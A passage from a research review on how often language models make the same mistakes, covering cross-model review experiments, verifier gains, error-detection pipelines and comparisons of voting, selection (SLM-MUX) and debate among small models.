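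The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them, partly because the cross-family pairs included some less accurate models. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

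Probes do not write text as reviewers do, but their errors were about as correlated as those in the models' yes-or-no answers. After Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers to say "true" as often as the first kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for the probes. The probes had less false agreement (9.1% against 13.3%), almost entirely because they were more accurate.

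The formula requires labelled claims, which a developer often doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no labels. It gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one must be true, so a model that accepts both has made an error. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor.

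The check fails when the models are consistently wrong, so it can find less as the models become more consistent. Suppose two models accept "the customer is owed $65" and reject "the customer is not owed $65", when the correct refund is $25. Neither has contradicted itself, so the check finds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor detected between 30% and 78% of false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims in each pair, it detected as little as 5%.

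It also depends on the two claims in each pair contradicting each other. If both claims are true, two models that correctly accept them will appear to share an error.

### How much the tests exaggerate

Multiple-choice questions make models' wrong answers more likely to coincide because there are few options. Two models that are both wrong on a true-or-false question must give the same answer, and two that are wrong on a three-option question will match half the time by chance. A model that writes a paragraph or a program can be wrong in many more ways. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can win a vote even when few models give it, and the developer can treat the disagreement as a sign of a problem. Kohli cautions that correlations may be different for open-ended writing and code review.

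The answer format doesn't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. Kohli's φ measures whether two judges fail on the same item, even if they choose different wrong labels. In the résumé test by Kim and colleagues, models gave scores from 1 to 10 instead of choosing an answer, and their deviations from human scores still correlated at about 0.65. The programs by AI coding agents described earlier were open-ended work, and they failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

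To estimate how much of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty, Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This kept the differences in difficulty but removed any other link between the judges, and φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Difficulty for people therefore explains only a small part of the correlation. But an item that is easy for people may be hard for every language model, and this method would not detect that.

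The cause of a shared failure matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, but hardly matters for deciding whether to trust a panel, because the vote is wrong either way. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark asked about a document missing from the prompt, and another depended on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model would not help with these questions, but supplying the document or the ruling might.

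Answer keys can also be wrong. One question in the Colombian benchmark had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one of the fifteen models gave the answer marked correct. In Kohli's data, all nine judges missed 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of items that people disagreed about most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people chose the label marked correct, so it is debatable whether the judges were wrong on such items. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine-judge panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, so disputed labels can't account for most of the correlation.

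### Whether small models make more varied mistakes

Most of these studies include few small models. Only one judge on Kohli's panel, Qwen3-32B, had a published size in the small range, and it was the most accurate on MNLI. Almost all models in the Colombian study were large or of undisclosed size, and the trading study and *Beyond Self-Checking* used leading commercial or frontier models.

The evidence on small models comes mainly from the other two studies. About three-quarters of the Hugging Face models that Kim and colleagues analysed have 35 billion parameters or fewer, but many are modified versions of the same few base models. Twelve of the 15 models that Gorbett and colleagues studied have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

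In the Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers rises with accuracy mainly among the more accurate models, so the data give little support for expecting more useful diversity from a group of small, less accurate ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies with different architectures, the regression predicts 39.8% agreement on wrong answers. The prediction is 39.4% if both are one standard deviation less accurate, and about 44.8% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues chose their models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so the data don't cover the weakest small models.

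Small models could make the same mistake more often than stronger models even if their errors really are less correlated, because they make more errors to begin with. By the formula for false agreement, two models that each accept 40% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, would both accept about 21% of them. That is almost four times the 5.5% that two models would both accept if each accepted 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.5.

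A low correlation can also be a sign of noise. Two reviewers that scored answers at random would have a correlation near zero and would be useless. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports average correlations of only about 0.02 to 0.04 between its weak verifiers' scores for candidate answers, and treats this as a sign of diversity that should help when the scores are combined. But these correlations are between scores rather than errors, so they don't show how much of the disagreement is useful.

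A direct test with small models suggests that the second model's accuracy matters more than its origin. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) paired models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families. It measured how well a second model's uncertainty about an answer, or the low probability it gave to that answer, separated right answers from wrong ones, and compared this with the generator's own uncertainty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the uncertainty of one generator, OLMo-7B, scored 0.774. Using a second model that was 21 to 29 percentage points more accurate raised this to between 0.81 and 0.88, taking the better of the two signals for each pair.

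When the two models had similar accuracy, using the second one usually worked less well than using the generator's own uncertainty. Qwen-7B scored 0.823 by itself, but only 0.748 with Llama-3-8B as the second model and 0.703 with Mistral-7B, although both were 7 or 8 points more accurate than Qwen-7B. In another set of results, a second model that was 7 points more accurate raised the score from 0.658 to 0.704. A small model from another family can therefore add information, but a developer would have to test each pair on the intended task to find out whether it does.

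## Controlled experiments in which one model reviews another's work

The measurements above compare models that answer the same questions separately. A reviewer reads finished work, so the mistakes it overlooks may differ from the ones it would make itself. Researchers test this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer reports, or by asking it to accept or reject answers the researchers have already graded.

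### Early results on self-correction

The simplest approach is to have a model review its own text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) summarises research from 2023 and 2024 that raised doubts about this. Huang and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models rated their own text above comparable text from other sources.

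Those findings concern models that are now several generations old, and many newer models check their work before answering without being told to. The old results explain why developers began separating the writer from the reviewer, but they don't measure how well a current model reviews itself.

Tsui (2026), a more recent study in the same summary, tested 14 open models and found that they often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it appeared in text from outside. If this happens partly because the text is presented as the model's own, moving it to a new conversation might be enough to fix the problem.

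### What a new conversation adds

*Cross-Context Review* tested that idea. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude reviewed the texts under several arrangements, and a program compared its reports with the list of planted errors.

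Claude's reviews had an F1 of 28.6% when it saw only the text in a fresh session. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session.

The paper's first version claimed a clear advantage over the single review as well. That claim rested on the first of three runs, in which the fresh-session reviews scored 37.2%. They scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two runs, and Song withdrew the claim in a corrected version.

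Even the comparison with the second look has a weakness, because the prompt for that look asked Claude to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. Errors it had already found may have counted as missed if it didn't repeat them. The study supports starting a new conversation for a repeat review, but it doesn't show that a new conversation works better than asking once in the old one.

### Ten ways of reviewing the same texts

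*When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's follow-up from October 2026, is the most direct test of cross-model review. It reuses the 30 texts and adds OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. Each reviewed every text three times with the user's original request and three times without it. With four kinds of review by Claude, that made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song later excluded 30 sessions with doubtful records and 14 that had failed.

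| Reviewer and what it saw | F1 | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, text and request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4, text only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session, text only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, original conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
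| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text and request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text and request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, text and request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second look in original conversation | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude's fresh-session review was not statistically significant. The sample of 30 texts was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two. Only the second look in the original conversation differed significantly from the fresh-session review.

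The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was wider, at 8.3 points when both were given the request. This suggests the choice of reviewer matters more than whether it comes from another developer, although the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

Flash is the closest the experiment comes to a small reviewer. It had the highest precision of any reviewer but the lowest catch rate, so its weakness was missing errors rather than inventing them. Flash is "lightweight" in the sense that Google sells it as a cheap model, but Google hasn't disclosed its size, so the result may not apply to an 8-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer.

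### Two reviews together

A different model could still be worth adding if it catches errors that Claude misses. To test this, Song combined one fresh-session review by Claude with one review by GPT-5.4. Both models saw only the text. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 | 56 |
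| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

The mixed pair found 85 errors (56 + 64 − 35), or 56.7%, while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. With the same number of calls, the mixed pair found 14 percentage points more (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22 points).

If the two models had missed errors independently, the formula for combined catch rates given earlier predicts that they would have found about 96 errors between them and shared about 24. They actually shared 35. GPT-5.4 noticed some errors that Claude overlooked, but fewer than an independent reviewer would be expected to notice.

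One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as two Claude reviews, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because it included a better reviewer. The proper control is two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 texts where that comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This 4.1-point advantage (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3) is much smaller than the 14-point advantage over two Claude reviews, and it may be due to chance.

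The result also varied between runs. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure uses the best of them. Across all pairings, mixed pairs found 67 to 85 errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 45 to 64. Even the worst mixed pair beat the best Claude pair, but the pairings reuse the same few runs, so they aren't separate confirmations. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

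Song also measured how much the reviewers' findings overlapped. On average, two fresh Claude sessions both found 52.2% of the errors that either found. The overlap was 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% for Claude and Flash. Claude's reviews in the original conversation had a 59.9% overlap with its fresh-session reviews, so there is no sign that starting a new conversation changed which errors Claude noticed. Changing the model apparently did, although some of the low overlap with Flash must come from how few errors Flash found.

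In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing models. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of large models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, while running the same model again caught no new ones.

This supports the claim that adding a different model finds more errors than running the same model again, but the comparison isn't budget-matched. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Litvak didn't check how many of these comments were right. The errors were in papers by human researchers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model misses its own mistakes.

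### Code, documents and a reviewer's own ignorance

Song's averages hide opposite results for code and tutorials. On code, Claude's fresh-session review had an F1 of 40.7%, higher than any reviewer from another developer. The best of those, GPT-5.4, scored 37.2%. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.1%. All six cross-model conditions, including those with Flash, the weakest reviewer overall, beat all four Claude conditions on tutorials.

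Song suggests that Claude understands its own programming habits, while another model brings different expectations to a document, but this is a guess. On code, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the planted errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but it scored lower because its precision was 35.6% against Claude's 46.9%. With only ten texts in each category and no confidence intervals, the reversal is a reason to test reviewers on the intended kind of work, but it is too uncertain to serve as a rule for choosing them.

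Using a different model as the reviewer also introduces that model's gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms from the cross-model reviewers (9.4%) to the reviewer's lack of knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. For example, a reviewer trained before a software library added a function might report a correct call to that function as an invention, and a generator that follows the review would then remove the call.

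The 9.4% figure is rough because a keyword search assigned the categories and nobody validated them. The total number of false alarms is also uncertain, because Song counted every report that matched no planted error as false, and some of these may have identified real defects that Claude introduced by accident while writing.

Reviewers' severity ratings are of limited help in telling correct findings from false alarms. Cross-model reviewers rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Claude rated only 28.2% of its false alarms that high.

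### Weaknesses in the main experiment

The design can't separate the effect of using a different model as the reviewer from the effect of using a more capable one. Claude wrote all the texts, and each capability tier contains just one reviewer. In a cleaner experiment, each of several models would both write and review, and the reviewers would include models of similar ability from the same developer and from different ones. The reviewers also ran in different software with different system instructions, which may have affected what they reported.

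The scoring program may also have miscounted errors, and nobody checked a sample of its matches by hand. A matching line number was enough for it to count an error as found, even if the reviewer described a different problem. The program also compared keywords, and the list of planted errors was in Korean. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, while most other reviews were in Korean. The program may therefore have missed some errors that Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

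The study's records are also incomplete. The session that ran Claude's reviews copied them into structured files without keeping the raw output. In one run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining Claude records are unverified. GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its reviews mentions the answer key, but that doesn't prove it had no access to the key.

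Song is unusually open about these faults and also looked for the effect in older public data. There, reviewers judged 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and mixed pairs had a catch rate 0.5 points higher than same-model pairs, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This doesn't support the main result, but the task and models differ too much for it to refute that result.

### When a weaker model reviews a stronger one

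Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the final program worked after review in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and tried each model as writer and as reviewer. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then had to return a finished program without running any code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Before review | After review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
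|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The two cross-model arrangements used the same pair of models but had opposite effects. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failed programs. GPT-5.5 fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failures and broke 13 working programs. In one case, it replaced a working method for computing medians with a new one that failed.

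The results fit better with the earlier account of correction and damage, in which a weak reviewer finds few errors to fix in a good draft and may break code that works, than with a simple theory of blind spots, which would predict a benefit whichever model reviewed the other. Reviewing its own drafts gave GPT-5.5 most of the improvement that Claude's review did, and Claude working alone still scored higher than any of GPT-5.5's reviewed programs. A developer with access to both models would have done best to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

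The prompt probably made the damage worse, because the reviewer always had to submit a program and had no separate step for deciding whether to intervene. The read-only workflow described earlier would have let the writer reject bad suggestions. Some of the benefit also required no insight into programming. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the same.

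A smaller experiment suggests that better detection may not lead to better programs. In August 2026, the blogger clementzach had two cheap commercial models, from OpenAI and Google, write and review solutions to about 400 short Python problems. A reviewer's odds of detecting a bug were about a third lower when the same model had written the program. Yet the share of faulty programs after review was practically the same either way, because reviews rarely fixed a broken program.

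### How much a small verifier can add

Most of these experiments involve large commercial models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tests models much closer in size to those that small-model users can run. Of its 37 models, 33 have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest has half a billion. The nine datasets cover Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge.

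The reviewer in this study, called a verifier, reads a question and a proposed answer, reasons about them, and says "correct" or "incorrect". It doesn't suggest a repair. If it rejects the answer, the generator tries again, and this continues until the verifier accepts something. The study defines the gain from verification as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − generator's accuracy

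The first term depends on the generator's accuracy, a, the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, t, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, w:

share of accepted answers that are correct = a × t ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × w)

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so about 82% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of about 22 points. If the verifier instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain drops to about 3 points.

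A verifier can be highly accurate and still provide no gain. For example, if a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer will also be right 95% of the time.

The formula assumes unlimited attempts and a generator that sometimes gets the question right. To test its predictions, the study ran the procedure with all 144 pairings of 12 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and allowed up to ten attempts per question. The predicted gains tracked the actual gains, more closely with ten attempts than with three. A developer can therefore estimate the benefit of a verifier from one round of marked answers before building the retry loop. The study doesn't compare the loop with a majority vote over the same number of answers, so it doesn't establish whether verification is the best use of those model calls.

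Verifiers from other families helped the most, and self-verification helped the least. More capable models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from models in other families. Verifiers also accepted more of the generator's wrong answers when their own solutions were worded similarly to the generator's.

Part of the cross-family advantage may arise because a strong verifier's cross-family average includes many generators weaker than the verifier, which leave more room for improvement. The verifier in the first example above, which adds 22 points to a generator with 60% accuracy, would add only about 3 points to one with 95% accuracy. The fact that verifiers accept more wrong answers from closely related models is better evidence of bias, although a strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot.

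Self-verification may also have produced only small gains because some models had already checked their work while answering. In the study, phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The older models gained more from a separate round of self-verification.

The results are less encouraging for small verifiers. Within each family, smaller models judged answers less accurately and rejected more correct ones, though larger models weren't always better at rejecting wrong answers, particularly those from their own family. The benefit of using a verifier from a different family grew with the verifier's ability, so very small verifiers gain the least from it.

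The gains also varied by task, and were largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking an answer, such as a filled grid, is much easier than producing it. They were smaller for factual questions because a verifier needs nearly the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it. A reviewer is therefore probably more useful for comparing a proposed refund with the price on an order than for deciding from memory whether consumer law requires the refund.

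### Proofreading when errors are rare

Planted errors can make a reviewer's precision look better than it would be in ordinary work. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, tested this on 1,000 real hospital reports with no planted errors, and doctors checked every report the system flagged.

The simplest system gave each full report to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with a single prompt asking it to find errors and discard false alarms. A second version first used a small, cheap model to strip out headers and notes. The third version also used one o3 call to list possible errors and a separate call to recheck each one.

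| System | Flagged reports with a real error | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Cleaned report, one prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Cleaned report, separate recheck | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

Every version of the system found 12 to 14 errors per 1,000 reports, but the full version cut the number of reports a doctor had to read from 191 to 88. It was also the cheapest to run, because cleaning shortened the reports and it rechecked only those already flagged. It still raised about five false alarms for each real error, mostly by objecting to acceptable medical phrasing or claiming contradictions that did not exist.

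The same model raised the alerts and rechecked them in separate sessions, so this was not cross-model review. The gain came from dividing the task and giving the second call a narrower question, but it also depended on the model's ability. When Kim, Lee and colleagues replaced o3 with the cheaper o4-mini, precision fell to 8.1%, which erased nearly all of the improvement. A small model may therefore be poor at filtering another model's alerts.

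The study can't give a catch rate because the doctors didn't read the reports that no system flagged. The precision estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 25.2%. The improvement wasn't statistically significant in two smaller collections of chest X-ray reports.

Dividing a review into more stages doesn't always help. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested a Google tool that reviews a software design in five stages, using fresh sessions. Given only the design, the tool caught 44.9% of the planted defects, while a single fresh-session review caught 50.4% in a fifth of the time. Three single reviews together caught 54.4%, in less time than one pass of the five-stage tool.

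### Whether an opinion counts as verification

Critics of model review object that a reviewer can't verify a claim without access to the evidence. If a reviewer sees only a message telling a customer that a refund has gone through, its approval doesn't confirm the refund, because the reviewer hasn't checked the payment record. The same applies to a citation that neither model has looked up.

Farrag's experiment quantifies this objection. It used 47 software designs, each with a scripted conversation in which a developer had agreed on the requirements. In one example, the developer asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design clearly specified five minutes. A fresh reviewer with only the design caught 0.2% of such conflicts. When the same model could also read the conversation, it caught 98.3%.

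The 0.2% is low because Farrag had discarded conflicts that trial reviewers could detect from the design alone. The 98.3% is more useful because it shows that the model could make the comparison once it had the conversation. A different model, or five of them, would have done no better without the conversation.

However, reviewers with access to evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude models a code repository, a description of a problem and a proposed fix. The models could write and run their own tests. Even at the highest effort setting used, each model accepted at least 45% of 55 wrong fixes that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. The true failure rate may be lower, because for 32 of those fixes the problem description may not have required the behaviour that made them count as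 wrong. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes code-review software.

Defenders of model review can reply that many errors are detectable from the text alone. Farrag also planted defects that a careful reader could find in the design, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve. The reviewer caught 88.4% of these without the conversation and 87.5% with it. When the design left out an agreed decision, the reviewer still caught 62.4% of cases without the conversation, presumably because the gap was noticeable, and 94.8% with it. Similarly, the radiology system never saw a scan, but it could detect when a report placed the same finding on the left in one sentence and on the right in another.

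A reviewer of this kind is useful for deciding where a person should look. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a trial in which AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught technical, coding and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context, so they complemented the human reviewers without replacing them. There was a similar gap in Litvak's experiment, where the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement about whether the researchers had reported every measure.

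Farrag proposes that review tools label each finding with the material needed to check it: two passages in the draft, a decision in the conversation, or a claim and the file it refers to. For the refund message, the label could read "compare with the payment record".

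## Benchmark comparisons of voting, selection and debate among small models

A developer can have several models answer the same question and use software to choose one answer, instead of having one model check another's work. The software can count votes or select the model that looks most reliable, and the models can debate before they vote. The main comparisons of these methods use models that fit on one or two graphics cards, so their results apply more directly to small models than those of most of the review experiments.

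### How SLM-MUX chooses an answer

SLM-MUX, the selection method by Wang and colleagues described earlier, uses the answer of the model whose answers are most consistent across repeated attempts. It relies on the observation that a model tends to repeat an answer when it is right and vary its answers when it is wrong. Each model's confidence score is the share of its attempts that gave its most frequent answer, and ties go to the model that was most accurate on an earlier set of questions.

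One of the paper's examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Elvis wants to save $1,125 in April, saving twice as much per day in the second half of the month as in the first. The problem is to find the daily amount for the second half, which is $50. Gemma 2 27B answered $50 all three times, so its confidence was 100%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8×7B each gave three different answers, only one of them right, so each had a confidence of 33%. The software therefore returned Gemma's answer.

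The method can fail when a model repeats the same wrong answer. In the example, $25 is the correct amount for only the first half of the month, but a model could easily give that answer every time. If Llama had done so, it would have tied with Gemma at 100%, and the software would have returned $25 because Llama was slightly more accurate on this kind of question (84% against 82%).

The theory behind the method assumes that wrong answers are scattered. Under that assumption, how often a model repeats its top answer approximates its chance of being right on that question. Wang and colleagues show that the probability of selecting the model most likely to be right is then at least:

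1 − 2(K − 1) × exp(−Nγ² ÷ 2)

Here K is the number of models, N is the number of answers from each, and γ (gamma) is the gap between the best and second-best models' chances of being right. The guarantee is very loose. With three models and a gap of 50 percentage points, it takes 30 answers per model to guarantee a 90% chance of selecting the best one. With three answers per model, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The case for SLM-MUX therefore depends on its test results.

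### What selection gained

In the main test, Llama, Mixtral and Gemma each gave three answers. The other benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Method | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single model | 56.8% | 38.9% | 84.2% |
| Best single model, vote over its own answers | 58.0% | 42.4% | 86.8% |
| Debate among the three models | 51.6% | 36.8% | 80.8% |
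| SLM-MUX | 61.8% | 42.1% | 87.8% |

SLM-MUX scored 3.8 points higher on MATH and 1.0 point higher on GSM8K than voting among the best single model's own answers, but 0.3 points lower on GPQA. The GPQA result fits the paper's finding that a model repeating an answer is a weaker sign that the answer is correct on GPQA than on the other benchmarks.

The paper's headline gains are larger. The introduction reports up to 6.7 points on MATH, 5.7 on GPQA and 4.8 on GSM8K, although the results table shows at most 6.4, 4.8 and 5.7. They come from carefully chosen pairs of models, such as Mistral Small 24B with Qwen2.5 7B. Two choices make the gains look larger. Wang and colleagues compare the method with the best single model's ordinary accuracy instead of a vote over that model's own answers, and they report whichever number of samples scored highest.

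With two answers per model, SLM-MUX scored 4.4 to 5.9 points higher than a plain vote over all the answers from both models. When each method used its best number of samples, the lead fell to 0.3 points on MATH, 1.2 on GPQA and 2.2 on GSM8K. Selection therefore seems most useful when a developer can generate only a few answers.

Adding more models soon stopped helping:

| Number of models | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
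|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (the best) | 78.2% | 48.0% | 90.2% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 50.2% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 81.1% | 51.8% | 91.3% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 49.2% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 45.2% | 90.8% |

On GPQA, five models together did worse than the best one alone, even though the chance that at least one of them had the right answer kept rising. Each new model can also be consistently wrong on questions that another gets right. To choose a group, Wang and colleagues scored every possible combination on about 500 practice questions:

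score = share of questions that at least one model gets right − share on which one model is consistently wrong while another is right

The method can also work for code. Because two correct programs rarely match word for word, the software measured how similar each model's five programs were to one another and chose the model with the most consistent set. Mistral Small 24B and a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 87.0% and 89.3% of the problems separately and 93.9% together. A weaker pair gained much less, solving 50.6% together compared with 48.5% for its better member alone.

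### Whether discussion makes small models worse

Wang and colleagues argue that small models shouldn't discuss their answers. They tested debate, a method in which one model merges the others' answers, and a method in which models check candidate answers from several angles. All three were designed for large models, and all three scored below the best small model on MATH and GPQA, although the checking method beat it on GSM8K (86.4% against 84.2%). The merging method lost 10.6 points on MATH, although the paper's text gives the maximum loss as 5.5 points, which is only the largest loss on GPQA.

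Debate itself lowered scores by 5.2 points on MATH and 1.9 on GPQA. Among three large models, it raised them by 0.4 and 2.0 points. The GPQA test had only 196 questions, so a difference of about two points is about four questions.

To explain the losses, the researchers used a language model to review the 242 small-model debates on MATH that ended in a wrong answer. It attributed 144 of them to groupthink, in which the models converged on a mistake. This count leaves out debates that corrected a mistake, so it can't show whether discussion did more harm than good.

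The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Gemma scored 56.8% on MATH alone, while its partners scored 48.6% and 31.6%. Any method that counts the weaker models' answers might score below Gemma, even if the models never see one another's answers. Isolating the effect of discussion requires comparing a debate with a vote among the same models.

### Debate against nine independent answers

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency using 23 open models, all but two with 32 billion parameters or fewer. They tested debate on five tasks in more than 5,500 runs. In the basic version, three copies of one model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The control was self-consistency with nine answers from the same model.

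| Task | One model | Vote of nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

Debate was clearly better than one model working alone, but no better than the vote. The only significant difference between debate and the vote was on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens.

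The fifth task was writing short biographies of computer scientists. Of the checkable claims, 64.6% were right across nine independent biographies, compared with 55.6% across three biographies after debate. This gap is harder to interpret because the two scores pool claims from different numbers of texts.

In the transcripts, models changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse (7.6% against 4.0% of cases), which doesn't support the idea that discussion mainly spreads mistakes. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed almost flat. Collecting extra independent answers corrects about as many errors as debate and takes less computation.

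Some developers assign each model a persona, hoping to get more varied reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues tried characters such as a pirate captain, a Roman jurist and a Zen master. Even the most varied teams scored 2.5 points below ordinary debate on average. Teams of three nearly identical characters did worse, losing 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, so variety did not cause the loss. However, all the characters came from a deliberately extreme list, so the result may not apply to a role that suits the task, such as an accountant checking a refund.

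### Debates between different models

In the next experiment, 80 teams of three different models debated the same kinds of questions. The control was again a vote over nine answers, three from each model. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the vote led by 0.93 points.

Debate did beat the vote by 0.44 points in teams made up entirely of strong models, and by 2.8 points on MMLU in groups of five that contained four different models, with the weakest included twice. With so many combinations tested, a few such results could be chance, and neither gain is large enough to justify debate as a default.

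The ability of the team members mattered far more than the method. Teams of three strong models scored 93.7% after debate, and teams of three weak ones scored 75.6%. Every mixed team scored between the two.

A developer with labelled examples can do better than a plain vote by giving more weight to the more accurate models. Weighting each vote by the model's accuracy increased the vote's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points, and the larger lead held on new questions. A standard weight for yes-or-no votes made the vote worse:

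log(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the model's accuracy. If p is below 50%, the weight is negative, so the model's vote counts against its own answer. That makes sense when there are only two options, but a model that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions is well above chance. With K options, the weight should be:

log(p × (K − 1) ÷ (1 − p))

For a model with 40% accuracy on four-option questions, the first formula gives −0.41 and the second gives 0.69.

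### Blank answers counted as wrong

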